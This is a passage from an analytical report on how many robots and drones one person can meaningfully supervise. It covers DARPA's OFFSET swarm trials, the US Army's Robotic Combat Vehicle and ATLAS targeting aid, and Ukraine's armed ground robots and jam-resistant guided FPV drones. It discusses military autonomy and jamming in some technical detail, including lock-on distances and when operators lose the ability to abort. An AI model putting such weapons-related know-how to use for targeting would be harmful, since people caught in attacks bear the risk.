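| 16 November | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Varied; up to 125 simulated | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 31 physical | None of 757 |
| 18 November, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 physical, 50 simulated | None of 1,046 |

The highest rate came in the hotel, with one of the smallest swarms, so the number of robots alone explains little. The causes of the peaks are more informative.

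On 16 November a large group of official visitors came to watch, and the team wanted as many robots in the air as possible. Many blocked one another over the launch area. The commander normally waited for the robots to clear the blockage on their own, but this time immediately began issuing extra orders. In the 35 minutes before most of the visitors left, 16 per cent of the scores were in overload, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. The longest overload of the shift lasted three minutes and 35 seconds and came after the visitors had gone, when the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many were neutralised and how many needed batteries.

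The longest overload came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing while the commander tried to get orders through to 30 simulated robots the team had switched to. Later in that shift, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, some of the older drones began falling out of the sky. Colleagues kept asking the commander to order the rest home, but the commander could not do so until position data came back.

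Both commanders also complained about having to choose robots individually when they could not trust the dispatcher, for example because it mixed simulated drones with real ones. Launching a real drone by mistake could have injured people working in the launch area. One commander felt "red lined" when choosing robots this way. The other never felt too overloaded to perform, but found shifts of more than three hours physically tiring.

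#### How far to trust the 3 per cent

The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload. Instead they used an average from a model of a person supervising one simulated aircraft, which may have hidden moments when the commander had too much to look at. They had expected vision to be a main part of the job, and one commander ranked it as the largest part. The noise meter also kept failing, and several shifts had no usable speech recordings.

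Other errors would make the estimates too high. Stress raises the heart rate, and on the visitors' day the estimates showed heavy physical work by someone who was barely moving, so some of the estimated overload was probably due to nerves. The commanders generally rated their own workload lower than the estimates.

Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used the console for several hours a week. Two of the paper's three authors worked for the company that built the console, and Adams had led the development of the workload method. DARPA planned a trial for February 2022 with a trained soldier commanding the swarm, which would have been a fairer test of whether an infantry unit could use it.

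In the main shifts with one commander, the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots, and only passed a hundred by adding simulated ones. Simulated robots are easier to supervise in one respect, because they always carry out their orders and never block each other. In an earlier exercise in Washington State, a single commander had up to 50 drones and 60 ground robots, but the workload study covers only the last exercise. The shift with 140 physical robots had two commanders, who divided the town between them. The commander whose workload the researchers measured found this easier, but the other found it harder, partly because it was not always clear whose order had caused something near the boundary.

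Other team members helped the commander run the swarm. They changed batteries, watched for safety, revived neutralised drones and looked after the dispatcher, and a colleague often told the commander which building to survey next. One person gave orders to OFFSET's robots, but the operator-to-vehicle ratio is much less impressive if it counts everyone needed to keep them going.

### Keeping the swarm working and judging what it does

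Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers the question in the paper's title with "Absolutely". The trials, which used real machines in bad weather with unreliable radios, are good evidence that one person can keep a swarm working by sending it out, noticing when it is stuck and redirecting it as information comes in. They hardly tested whether one person can judge each thing the swarm does, which is another meaning of "supervise".

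The robots identified civilians and fighters by looking up the printed codes in a table, which removed most of the need for judgement. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes, and that showing the commander its confidence levels could add to the workload. The commander saw icons, much as the Patriot crews did. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the network had little capacity. Inside buildings, the robots lost contact altogether.

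Suppose a commander orders surveys of 20 buildings, which occupy 100 drones, and each drone finds one person who may be armed. Giving the 20 orders is easy compared with judging the 100 cases. If each case takes 15 seconds to judge, the commander needs 25 minutes, but the drones can fly for at most 20. A normal workload score is not evidence of careful judgement, because accepting every identification unchecked takes little effort.

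Sometimes the commander could not see where the robots were, because position data arrived at least half a minute late when the network slowed down. The team kept giving orders although everybody knew the display was wrong. "We were flying blind," one commander told the researchers. That risk may be acceptable in a survey of empty buildings, but it would be much harder to defend in the armed swarm tests of 2026.

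*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested an experimental console of the same name with six experienced pilots, who supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. This console also has a model of the site on a virtual table, but the pilot can take over any one drone by hand while the others continue. The pilots kept a good picture of the situation with five to ten drones. With more, they stopped following the fleet and reacted to problems as they came up. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, but the result is far closer to the laboratory estimates than to OFFSET's hundred, probably because these pilots were following individual drones and not just tactics.

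### When the links are cut

Lost contact was a nuisance in OFFSET, but another DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), planned for it. CODE developed software for larger drones that have to operate where an enemy jams radio and satellite navigation. In flight tests in Arizona in 2018, a mission commander gave objectives to up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones, which shared what they found and divided the work among themselves. When the testers cut the links, the aircraft kept to their objectives and continued to search for and engage simulated targets, including some that nobody had known about beforehand.

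The aircraft stayed useful under jamming, but the commander could not supervise them once the link was lost. For a target that appeared later, the commander had contributed only the objectives and limits set beforehand. With the link down, a commander cannot stop any aircraft, whether the swarm has one or thirty.

### When the swarm changes size

The number of robots in OFFSET rose and fell throughout a shift, as hazards neutralised them in groups and the team sent them out again. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) examined how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

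Compared with when the swarm had been the same size all along, people tended to report the same or less workload after a small increase in its size. After a small decrease, they tended to report the same or more, as if they still felt some of the earlier effort. Both effects disappeared with changes of eight drones or more, which the researchers interpret as a mental reset. Small changes had no clear effect on accuracy, but people were less accurate after a large increase and slightly more accurate after a large decrease.

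Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add robots a few at a time and use larger changes to clear the lingering workload, but they did not test a console that does either. Their accuracy results support large reductions but not large additions. A commander who loses 30 drones at once cannot choose the size of the change, although a console could release the replacements gradually. The task was also much simpler than commanding a swarm, since participants gave no orders and software could often have reported a missing drone.

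### Which remedies anyone has tested

Several of the console features in these studies look promising, but the evidence for them varies.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Group tactics, with software choosing the robots | Used throughout OFFSET; commanders found choosing robots by hand slower and more error-prone |
| A virtual model of the town, with less important icons hidden | Used in OFFSET; Adams and colleagues did not compare it with a flat map |
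| A second commander | One shift, with one of the two measured |
| Live video from the robots | Tried in earlier OFFSET exercises and found of little use |
| Switching between the whole fleet and one drone | Tried in simulation by six pilots |
| Adding robots gradually | Recommended by Hunt and colleagues, not tested |
| Adjusting the automation to the operator's workload | Tested in a laboratory with one simulated aircraft, not with a swarm |

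The last of these draws on laboratory work by Adams's group, in which software estimated the operator's workload as it changed and adjusted how much the machine did. Performance improved. This approach would probably also help a swarm commander with navigation or battery changes, but it could be dangerous for the use of force, because the machine would take over decisions when the commander was least able to check them.

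## Armed ground robots: the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle and Ukraine's gun robots

The US Army and Ukraine have both mounted guns on remotely driven ground vehicles, whereas OFFSET's ground robots carried no live weapons. The Army worked on its Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) from 2019 to 2025 without fielding it, while Ukraine sends much cheaper robots into combat. In both countries, people still do most of the driving and usually decide when to fire.

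### Why driving is harder than flying

A drone that loses its radio link for half a second at 10,000 feet is still at 10,000 feet afterwards, but a ground vehicle may have reached a ditch. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on new combat vehicles, made this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Army Robots Go Rolling Along*. Civilian self-driving software did not solve the problem for him, because it was designed for smooth roads with kerbs and signs. A combat driver also has to stay off ridge lines and avoid exposing the vehicle's underside to the enemy. Coffman said that training a sergeant to do this well takes about nine years, and he did not expect a machine to match one before 2035.

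A camera near the ground also shows less than one in the air. A hedge or a fold in the land hides what is behind it and can weaken the radio signal that carries the video, so the link can be at its worst where the operator most needs a clear picture.

Even a working link adds delay, because video takes time to reach the operator and commands take time to travel back. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot remotely with different amounts of delay. They slowed down as the delay grew, with the first significant drop between 200 and 300 milliseconds, but even so they steered less accurately. In another civilian test, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the vehicle took up to 750 milliseconds to respond to the steering. The researchers considered it safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, it would travel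 about four metres in 750 milliseconds.

Delay affects shooting as well. If the video arrives 300 milliseconds late and the command to fire takes another 200, a soldier running at four metres a second moves two metres between the image the gunner acts on and the shot. Software can correct the aim by predicting his path, but the gunner's decision to fire is still based on an outdated image. With the same delays, a gun firing eight rounds a second would fire four more rounds after a child ran into the line of fire, even if the gunner reacted instantly.

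### Two soldiers for each robot, and then more

The Army planned light, medium and heavy robots, the largest weighing up to 30 tons, to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. Soldiers would control them from another armoured vehicle a few kilometres away. One soldier drove each robot and another operated its sensors and weapon. The U.S. Army's *Initial prototypes for Next-Gen Combat Vehicle to focus on manned-unmanned teaming* reports that officials already hoped to need only one soldier per robot. Coffman wanted one soldier for every twelve robots, in 2035 or later.

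In 2020 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tested four robots and two control vehicles for about a month. According to the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*, Coffman praised the robots' "exceptional" ability to identify enemy positions but wanted more precision. Sergeant Scott Conklin, one of the operators, said that two people could handle the extra workload. However, Joseph Lacdan of the Army News Service reported that the frantic pace of working with the 360-degree cameras made the robots hard to operate. These cameras remove blind spots but give two people far more to watch.

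Defense News (2020) reports that operators needed only about 30 minutes of training, and Coffman said this was partly because they had grown up with video games. That may be enough time to learn the controls, but it cannot replace the nine years of practice in using terrain that he had described a year earlier.

By 2024 the Army expected each control vehicle to carry five soldiers: a driver and two pairs of operators, each pair controlling one robot. Two control vehicles should have been enough for the four robots in an exercise that July, but the platoon needed a third. Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024) estimates that the third vehicle added five soldiers, although the Army did not publish the new crew sizes.

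| Arrangement | Soldiers | Robots | Soldiers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operators only, 2020 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan in early 2024, with the control vehicle's driver | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| July 2024, if the third vehicle also carried five | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| Coffman's hope for 2035 or later | 1 | 12 | 0.08 |

The driving software was probably one reason. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service quoted an Army official who called the off-road software "not that great" and said it needed "a lot of intervention where the soldier has to step in". Frequent interventions reduce the number of robots one operator can control, and she cannot safely switch to another robot if she does not know when the first will next need intervention.

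The Army halted the programme in May 2025 because it did not want to choose a single supplier and pay "almost $3 million per copy", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The report interprets the decision as a move towards something cheaper. A successor followed in August with a price limit of $650,000 per vehicle, according to the events company IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. The RCV no longer appears among the Army programmes in GAO's 2026 *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. Because the Army's stated reasons were price and dependence on one supplier, the cancellation does not show how many robots a soldier can control.

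### ATLAS and the gunner's judgment

In 2019 Coffman described robots that might aim by themselves but would fire only on a person's command. The Army was pursuing a similar division of work in the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), an aid that finds and ranks targets for the gunner of a ground combat vehicle. In its first notice to industry, quoted in Defense Daily, the Army asked for technology to "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3x faster than the current manual process".

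The Army reworded the notice after press reports that it was turning tanks into autonomous killers, stressing that ATLAS would comply with Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. An official said the project was not about "putting the machine in a position to kill anybody". OODA Loop, a news site, describes the policy as requiring a human veto, but the policy's actual standard, appropriate human judgment, is less strict. By 2020 the Army had also changed "Automated" in the system's name to "Aided". But Thompson (2020), *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, an Army video, still promises that crews can engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one.

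The table shows how an aid of this kind divides a gunner's work.

| Task | What the software does | What the gunner can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Search the area | Scans the sensor images | A missed target, if she also searches for herself |
| Notice an object | Marks it on the screen | A false mark, if the image is clear enough |
| Identify it | Suggests what it is | A wrong label, if she examines the object before accepting it |
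| Choose which target comes first | Ranks the targets | A bad order, if she compares them |
| Aim | Points the weapon | Aim at the wrong object |
| Decide to fire | Nothing | Any earlier mistake, in the time that remains |

The gunner makes the final decision, but the software has already chosen what she looks at and suggested what it is. Whether she has time to disagree depends on which steps are shortened to meet the Army's target of a threefold increase in speed. Suppose a manual engagement takes 30 seconds, so the target allows ten. If searching and aiming took 20 of the 30 seconds and the software now does both instantly, the gunner still has her original ten seconds for judgment. If judgment took 15 seconds, she has to cut it to ten.

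A gunner searching by hand sees the ground around a target, including any farmhouse or group of people on foot. An aid that turns her view straight to a marked vehicle saves search time but leaves her knowing less about the vehicle's surroundings. A wider picture beside the close-up would help if she had time to look at it.

### Who steers and who fires in Ukraine

Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*. They mainly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, which spares soldiers dangerous work. The best-known armed type is the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. An operator controls it from a tablet and sees through narrow-angle, wide-angle and thermal cameras. Its software can either flag anything that moves, including civilians and friendly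 troops, or look specifically for enemy soldiers.

A commander known as Makar leads NC13, the armed-robot company of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026), he describes a guard shift. The operator sets a sector, and the turret sweeps it by itself. When the software detects movement or heat, it tracks the object and alerts the operator, who decides whether to fire. According to Ukrainska Pravda, this management by consent is meant to avoid friendly fire. If the link fails, the gun doesn't fire, which protects a passing civilian but leaves the position undefended. A jammed round also stops the gun, and usually nobody is nearby to clear it.

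Grenade launchers may work differently. Makar says an operator can mark the edges of a wood, and that if infantry are moving there, the turret "will independently engage targets across that zone in a zigzag pattern". Taken literally, this means the operator approves an area and the software chooses where in it to fire. Even if the operator has checked the wood for civilians, some could enter later.

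The number of people per robot depends on the task. Ukrainska Pravda reports that one operator can cover three or four sectors with stationary robots, which may wait for days. A moving robot requires more people. Frontline Robotics, which makes a grenade-launcher turret, describes two operators driving a robot through tree lines from 20 to 50 kilometres away, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Get Weapons Turrets to Hunt Russian Infiltration Teams* (2026). Other soldiers fly drones overhead, plan the route and maintain the vehicle. Makar told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that a remote machine gunner is harder to train than an ordinary one. His unit's course lasts a month and a half. He also says that robots do not replace people, because people have to operate and maintain them.

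In November 2026, Axe (2026) reported that Ukraine had attacked Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and that Russian drones had defeated the attack. With two operators each, 28 robots would need 56 people at the controls. That may still be a good exchange for an army short of infantry, since the failed attackers were machines.

Distance can also make restraint easier. In 2025 NC13's robots approached a Russian position they were meant to destroy, and the soldiers inside surrendered. An infantryman at the entrance might have fired first to protect himself, but an operator in a shelter can wait a few seconds and risk the robot. Elke Schwarz, who studies military technology at Queen Mary University of London, warns in TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare* that fighting from a distance may also lower the threshold for using force. This single case does not show how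 operators behave when they are unsure whether the people on the screen are soldiers.

### The position held for forty-five days

The most widely repeated claim about these robots is that one Droid TW 12.7 held a position in place of infantry for 45 days in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) reports that the claim first appeared in an interview Makar gave to DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer. In December the brigade's parent corps released a video. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, states that the robot's fire stopped every attempt to break through and that the unit lost nobody.

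A corps spokesperson later said in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) that drones overhead watched the approaches to a road junction and reported enemy movement. Once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator, about ten kilometres away, received a signal and fired the robot's machine gun. Unlike the Patriot crews in 2003, the operator had a second source of information, the aerial view, in addition to the robot's own cameras and software.

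Servicing interrupted the robot's 45 days of duty. A crew about four kilometres from the front serviced it every two days, which took four hours at first and two once the unit had more batteries, according to Charter 97 (2026). At four hours in every 48, the junction would have been without its robot about 8 per cent of the time. UNITED24 Media describes shorter shifts, with the operator sending the robot out each morning, while Makar told Ukrainska Pravda that it was on duty "nearly every day". These accounts are hard to reconcile.

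Reports also disagree on the dates. Washington Technology places the operation in summer 2025, whereas Kyiv Post gives late October and early November, too short a period for 45 days. The brigade did not reveal the exact location. All the detailed accounts originate with the brigade, its corps or the manufacturer, each of which had a reason to promote the robot. The video supports the claim that the robot fired from a position near the front, but not the claimed length of the deployment or number of attacks it stopped.

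An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief exaggerated the story, turning the single robot at a junction into a "robot army" that held positions for 45 days. A remotely operated gun probably did repeated guard duty in place of infantry over several weeks. There is much weaker evidence that a robot can hold ground without people close enough to supply it.

### Where the driver's attention goes

Automating the driving reduces the demands on operators. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson et al., 2022) compared search-and-rescue missions run by robots alone with missions in which two operators helped the robots. The operators rated the mental demand significantly lower when the robots explored alone, even though they steered by hand for only about two minutes per mission when helping. The robots were unarmed, so the ratings do not show whether operators would use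 the spare attention to judge targets better. Porat and colleagues' test with ground robots suggests that they could, since people identified hazards three times as fast when someone else drove.

The RCV's gunner sat beside a separate driver, so software that drove perfectly would have freed the driver's attention but left the gunner's task much the same. The Army could have kept the driver to check each target independently. Its stated aim was instead to have one soldier control each robot, and eventually twelve robots, which would give each robot an average of five seconds of attention a minute.

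The Army applied the same reasoning to crewed vehicles. Its 2020 requirements for a new fighting vehicle specified a crew of two, which the previous year's had not. Breaking Defense (2020) reports that the remote-controlled robots had impressed the Army. In Ukraine, a stationary gun needs no driver, and its operator uses the spare attention to cover three or four sectors.

Automated driving would improve firing decisions most where one person both steers and shoots, as the operator of a single Droid may have to. The operator could study the people in front of the robot instead of the ground, but would lose that advantage if a commander also assigned them a second robot to watch.

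## Ukraine: jamming, operator losses and drones that finish the attack alone

Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026), but flying drones do most of the attacking. Drones account for over 95% of strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, cited in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). Many of the flying drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that the pilot steers into the target using video from the drone's own camera. Russian jammers cut the radio link the pilot needs to steer, and Ukraine has responded with software that can complete the attack without the pilot.

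### An attack flown by hand

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) writes that operating an FPV drone takes at least two people. The pilot wears goggles that show what the drone's camera sees. The drone has no compass or satellite receiver, so a navigator gives the pilot directions. The navigator can usually see both the FPV video and video from other drones that are tracking the target. In good conditions, the strike comes about 15 minutes after the request. But an FPV drone can't really hover or fly slowly, so a pilot who has doubts about a target cannot stop to study it.

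The radio link tends to fail at the end of the flight, when the pilot most needs it. The crew may be ten kilometres away, and buildings and hills block the signal as the drone descends. Some pilots climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia will carry it there after they lose control. So even when a pilot flies the attack by hand, the last chance to turn away can come seconds before impact.

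Jammers cause the same loss deliberately by flooding the drone's frequencies with noise. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that protect 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position. Larger ones cover much wider areas. By Jajcay's count, 31 per cent of his team's sorties failed because of enemy jamming. Another 3 per cent failed because Ukrainian units had switched on their own jammers without warning, and at least 3 per cent because another drone was using the same frequency.

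### The same attack with terminal guidance

Terminal guidance leaves most of the flight to the pilot. CSIS describes the VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a code before the mission and flies the drone by hand, with an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen to help her identify targets. The screen also shows how strong the jamming is. If the jamming becomes severe, she can switch on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. Once she has confirmed the target by eye, she locks on, and the drone makes its final descent by itself. While the link lasts, she can still adjust the aim slightly with one stick.

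The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack, on a warehouse near the Russian border where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Jamming had already stopped two hand-flown drones. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, then tried a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by former Google head Eric Schmidt's venture. Bober checked the video against a digital map and agreed they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone dived. It lost its link on the way down but carried on and exploded against an outer wall.

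How late an operator can call off such an attack depends on the link and the product. The newspaper also watched a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes an add-on guidance module. The pilot locked on to a moving car, took his hands off the controller and let the unarmed drone dive almost to the windscreen before he retook control and turned it away. He could do this because nobody was jamming the link. For the VGI-9, CSIS mentions only small corrections after lock-on, which would let a pilot choose a weaker spot on a tank but might not let the pilot call off the attack.

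By summer 2025 NORDA's module could lock on from 2,000 metres, a distance that a drone flying at 25 metres a second would cover in 80 seconds. If the target has a jammer with a range of 250 metres, the operator can call off the attack during the first 70 seconds but not the last ten. According to CSIS, the signal can also lag by two or three seconds, which shortens the operator's time further. In ten seconds a truck at 50 km/h travels about 140 metres, far enough to leave an empty road and enter a village street. If a larger jammer cuts the link just after lock-on, the operator has no control for the full 80 seconds. Locking on from further away makes jamming easier to overcome, but it also lengthens the time in which the operator may be unable to stop the drone.

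The operator must judge from the picture before lock-on whether she has chosen the right target. The guidance software does not check her choice and only has to keep following the object she marked. That was easier in the NORDA test than it would be in combat, because the car was alone, in daylight and always in view. The test therefore could not show whether the lock would stay on a truck overtaking a bus.

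### How often the drones hit

The published hit rates come from soldiers, officials and manufacturers, and none appears to have been independently audited. An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rate for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the guidance company The Fourth Law, described preliminary results from one brigade that used its products to the Kyiv Independent. The trade site DroneXL (2026) gives a figure for Schmidt's drones in its summary of the New York Times investigation.

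| Who gave the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Jajcay, from his own team's sorties | 43%, or 20–30% if requests the team had to decline count as failures | Not used |
| Unnamed official, 2024 | 30–50% | Not given |
| Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Not given |
| CSIS's overall estimate | 10–20% | 70–80% |
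| The Fourth Law's founder, on one brigade | 20% | 80% |
| DroneXL, on Schmidt's drones | Not given | Over 70% |

Jajcay's figures allow a rough check of the higher claims. If guidance had saved every sortie that his team lost to enemy jamming, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent, which is within CSIS's range. In practice it would have saved fewer, because jamming can also stop a drone before the pilot has found a target to lock on to. But guidance should also prevent some ordinary misses. A rate of 70 per cent or more is therefore plausible in good conditions but probably too high for an average day.

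Hits can also have different results. CSIS explains that guided drones hit within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone will probably strike the tank but not necessarily its weakest point. A captain in the Khartia Brigade, in which Lipa and Bober serve, told the New York Times that AI-enabled weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This is consistent with the table, because guidance helps most when the pilot is inexperienced or the link is bad, and an expert with a clear picture may still do better by hand.

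Ukraine ran a more formal trial in September 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that seven companies took part, along with Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controller. LB.ua (2026) reports that six of the seven passed, and that a pass required two hits in three attempts. A system that hits 70 per cent of the time would pass this test about 78 per cent of the time, so the result fits the companies' claims. But three attempts each are too few to confirm those claims, and the pass mark did not measure whether a drone could avoid hitting the wrong vehicle.

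The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. Such strikes were a small share of the total to begin with. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, a year in which Ukraine used over 200,000 FPV drones a month on average, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, so its modules would have equipped about 2 per cent of the drones used that year. The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common.

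### Hunted crews and units below strength

Ukraine is automating its drones partly because Russia jams them and hunts the people who fly them. The Cipher Brief reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has struck Ukrainian forces well behind the front since 2024, and that one brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week. Another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas. These are probably extreme cases. The roads that crews and their supplies travel on are also dangerous. A serviceman quoted by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, said in 2025 that Russian forces hit two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, so soldiers had to carry supplies on foot. A wounded operator may wait one to three days for evacuation.

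Replacing these people is difficult. The Cipher Brief puts front-line units at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, with some as low as 30 per cent. When Fedorov became defence minister, he disclosed that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. One commander told The Cipher Brief, "We don't have infantry. We do drones." Drones save less manpower than it might seem, because even the smallest can need up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist.

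Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield". The near-term aim is to let them control drones from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate aim is full drone autonomy. An operator in Kyiv can judge a target as well as one in a trench, and perhaps better because she is not under fire, but full autonomy would remove her judgement from the attack. Remote control can still lead towards full autonomy, because a drone flown from far away depends on a longer chain of communication links, any of which may fail.

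CSIS heard the same goal from many officers and manufacturers, although Ukraine had not written it into a formal strategy. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and less time to train them, so it also benefits from guidance that makes drones easier to fly. According to Jajcay, the standard drone pilot course takes about five weeks, while soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. This lets more soldiers operate drones but brings back Bainbridge's problem. A pilot who has always relied on lock-on may not be able to fly the last 500 metres by hand when the software picks up the wrong object.

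CSIS reports that units can often destroy a target with one or two guided drones instead of eight or nine. A basic guidance module from The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100, and Jajcay estimates that a sortie uses about $500 in materials.

Some FPV drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without a radio signal. The pilot can see the target and turn away until the last second. But with ten kilometres of cable, the drone costs about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and it cannot easily circle a target or double back without tangling the line. Cable was also in short supply when Jajcay wrote. For some attacks, Ukraine could therefore pay more to keep a pilot in control, rather than lose a drone to jamming or let it finish the attack unsupervised.

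### One operator with several drones

Software that handles navigation also lets one person direct several drones. Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, flies FPV drones to a chosen area and keeps them circling there until the operator identifies targets and orders the drones to strike them. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of the New York Times article, says one operator can manage dozens of drones this way. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that Pasika had been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time.

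With Pasika, the operator still chooses the targets, but she has little time to do so in a massed assault. If 20 drones are already circling when infantry appear in a tree line, she can attack without waiting for each drone to fly out from the launch site. That wait slows a hand-flown attack, but it also gives the crew several minutes to check the target again.

In September 2025 Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, reported its first success with a group of one scout and two bombers. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then attack it automatically, coordinating when each drops its bombs. The operator can abort the mission. A planner and a navigator work alongside the operator, so the usual group has three people for three drones. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, which would need considerably fewer people per drone if the crew stayed the same size,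 although people would still have to arm and launch the additional drones.

Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by sight. The Straits Times explains that each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which marks its place in the order of attack. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it attacks the first target instead. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead the drones behind it to do the same. Smoke or low cloud could therefore change which drone attacks which target after the people who launched them have set the order.

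Companies and independent analysts differ greatly on how widely this technology is used. Fink and Westlake (2026), who help develop Swarmer's software, write in *NATO Drones* that it has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They do not claim that every mission involved a group of drones. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* concluded in July 2026 that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. The two statements can both be true, because RUSI uses "swarm" to mean a group of drones that react to new situations together, and software can support a mission by a single drone.

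RUSI prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what exists today. This describes Pasika better and emphasizes the person who has to supervise the machines, but it can make the crew sound smaller than it is. According to the same article, drivers, engineers, bomb makers and specialists in communications and jamming support each operator. Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist in March 2026 that mature swarms of tens of drones were two or three years away, mainly because it is hard to build radio networks that let so many drones share data.

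### Approval in name, and drones under nobody's control

Ukraine's official position is that a person still decides on every strike. The Cipher Brief objects that this safeguard can become a formality once the conditions that make it meaningful are gone. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or more than one a minute. People check the results before anyone fires, but tired analysts may approve whatever the software has marked.

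The 12,000 detections alone do not prove that this happens. Many analysts and units share them, and a crew that attacks one with a hand-flown drone will spend several minutes looking at it. The pilot also has to watch the target throughout the dive. The objection is stronger where one operator approves targets for many drones. Dunlap's experiment with simulated combat drones suggested that people who see mostly correct proposals can stop examining them.

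Supporters of guidance reasonably reply that nobody controls a manual drone once it is jammed. It carries up to a kilogram and a half of explosive and comes down wherever its momentum takes it. A guided drone that loses its link keeps flying towards the object a person chose. At Borysivka, the guided drone probably carried out Lipa's decision better than a third hand-flown one would have. Guidance can therefore make an attack follow the operator's judgement more closely when the alternative is a random crash.

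A jammed manual drone often just crashes in a field, but a guided drone with a mistaken target flies on and hits it, and an operator who notices the mistake may have no link to stop the drone. Designers could make the drone abort whenever it loses contact, but then any jammer near the target would defeat it, which the guidance is mainly meant to prevent. Guidance therefore works best when the operator has identified the target well, locks on from a short distance and knows that nobody else is nearby.

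Autonomy also works better in air defence. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, an interceptor designed to destroy attacking drones without a person approving each one, because delay during a mass attack could kill more people than mistakes would. Ukraine has sometimes kept human approval even in air defence. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes a combat trial in June 2026 in which an operator selected a Russian attack drone with one click and the interceptor completed the attack by itself. An attack drone has nobody on board, so the main risk is that the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone. Patriot's software made a similar mistake in 2003, when it classified aircraft as missiles.

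### Target areas drawn before launch

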